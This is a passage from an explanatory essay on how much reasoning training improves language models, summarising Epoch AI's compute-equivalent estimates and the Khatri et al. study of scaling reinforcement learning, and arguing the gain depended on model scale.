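Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much extra training compute would match the gain from reasoning. They worked out how scores had risen with training compute in OpenAI's earlier models. From that trend, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much compute to match the reasoning model o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, and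 were typically about 10. Ho and Berg also compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half the gain to the reasoning training and half to the extra time the model spends on each answer.

The extra time requires more computation. Extended thinking made one Claude model write 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. The gain in performance varies by subject. It was large in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and close to zero on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken.

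A tenfold gain equals slightly less than one year of combined growth in compute and algorithms at the rates Ho and colleagues reported. Reasoning training was therefore a big idea by the standards of the field, but again too small to count as a substantial discontinuity. The gain would look bigger on competition mathematics, because ordinary models were improving slowly there.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to compare ways of training language models with reinforcement learning. Most of their tests used a model with 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They combined the best existing techniques into one recipe, then removed each technique in turn and trained the model again.

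Removing any one component of the recipe barely affected the model's eventual performance, though it usually slowed learning. Some components had seemed crucial before. Doing the final calculations with higher numerical precision raised the eventual success rate from 52 to 61 per cent in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model in the finished version. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run also closely predicted the results at 100,000 hours.

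Khatri and colleagues compared versions of reasoning training with one another, but not with a model that had no reasoning training. Their results look like many small improvements, but they are also compatible with one large insight followed by a lot of ordinary engineering, which is roughly how the transformer developed. Here the insight would be that models can learn to reason from their own successful attempts.

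Reasoning training probably also depends on scale, though Forethought notes that nobody has measured its gain across a wide range of compute. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the model made 16 attempts at each problem and learned nothing from a problem if every attempt failed. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries has about a 1 in 600 chance of succeeding at least once in 16, compared with 81 per cent for a model that succeeds one time in ten. The method is therefore nearly useless on problems far beyond a model's ability, but it helps a lot once the model can sometimes solve them.

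Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model given a sixth as much reasoning training did better than their 8-billion-parameter model. Ho suspects that such training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If he is right, a researcher who had the idea in 2019 would have seen it fail, and its success a few years later owed as much to the growth of ordinary language models as to the insight.
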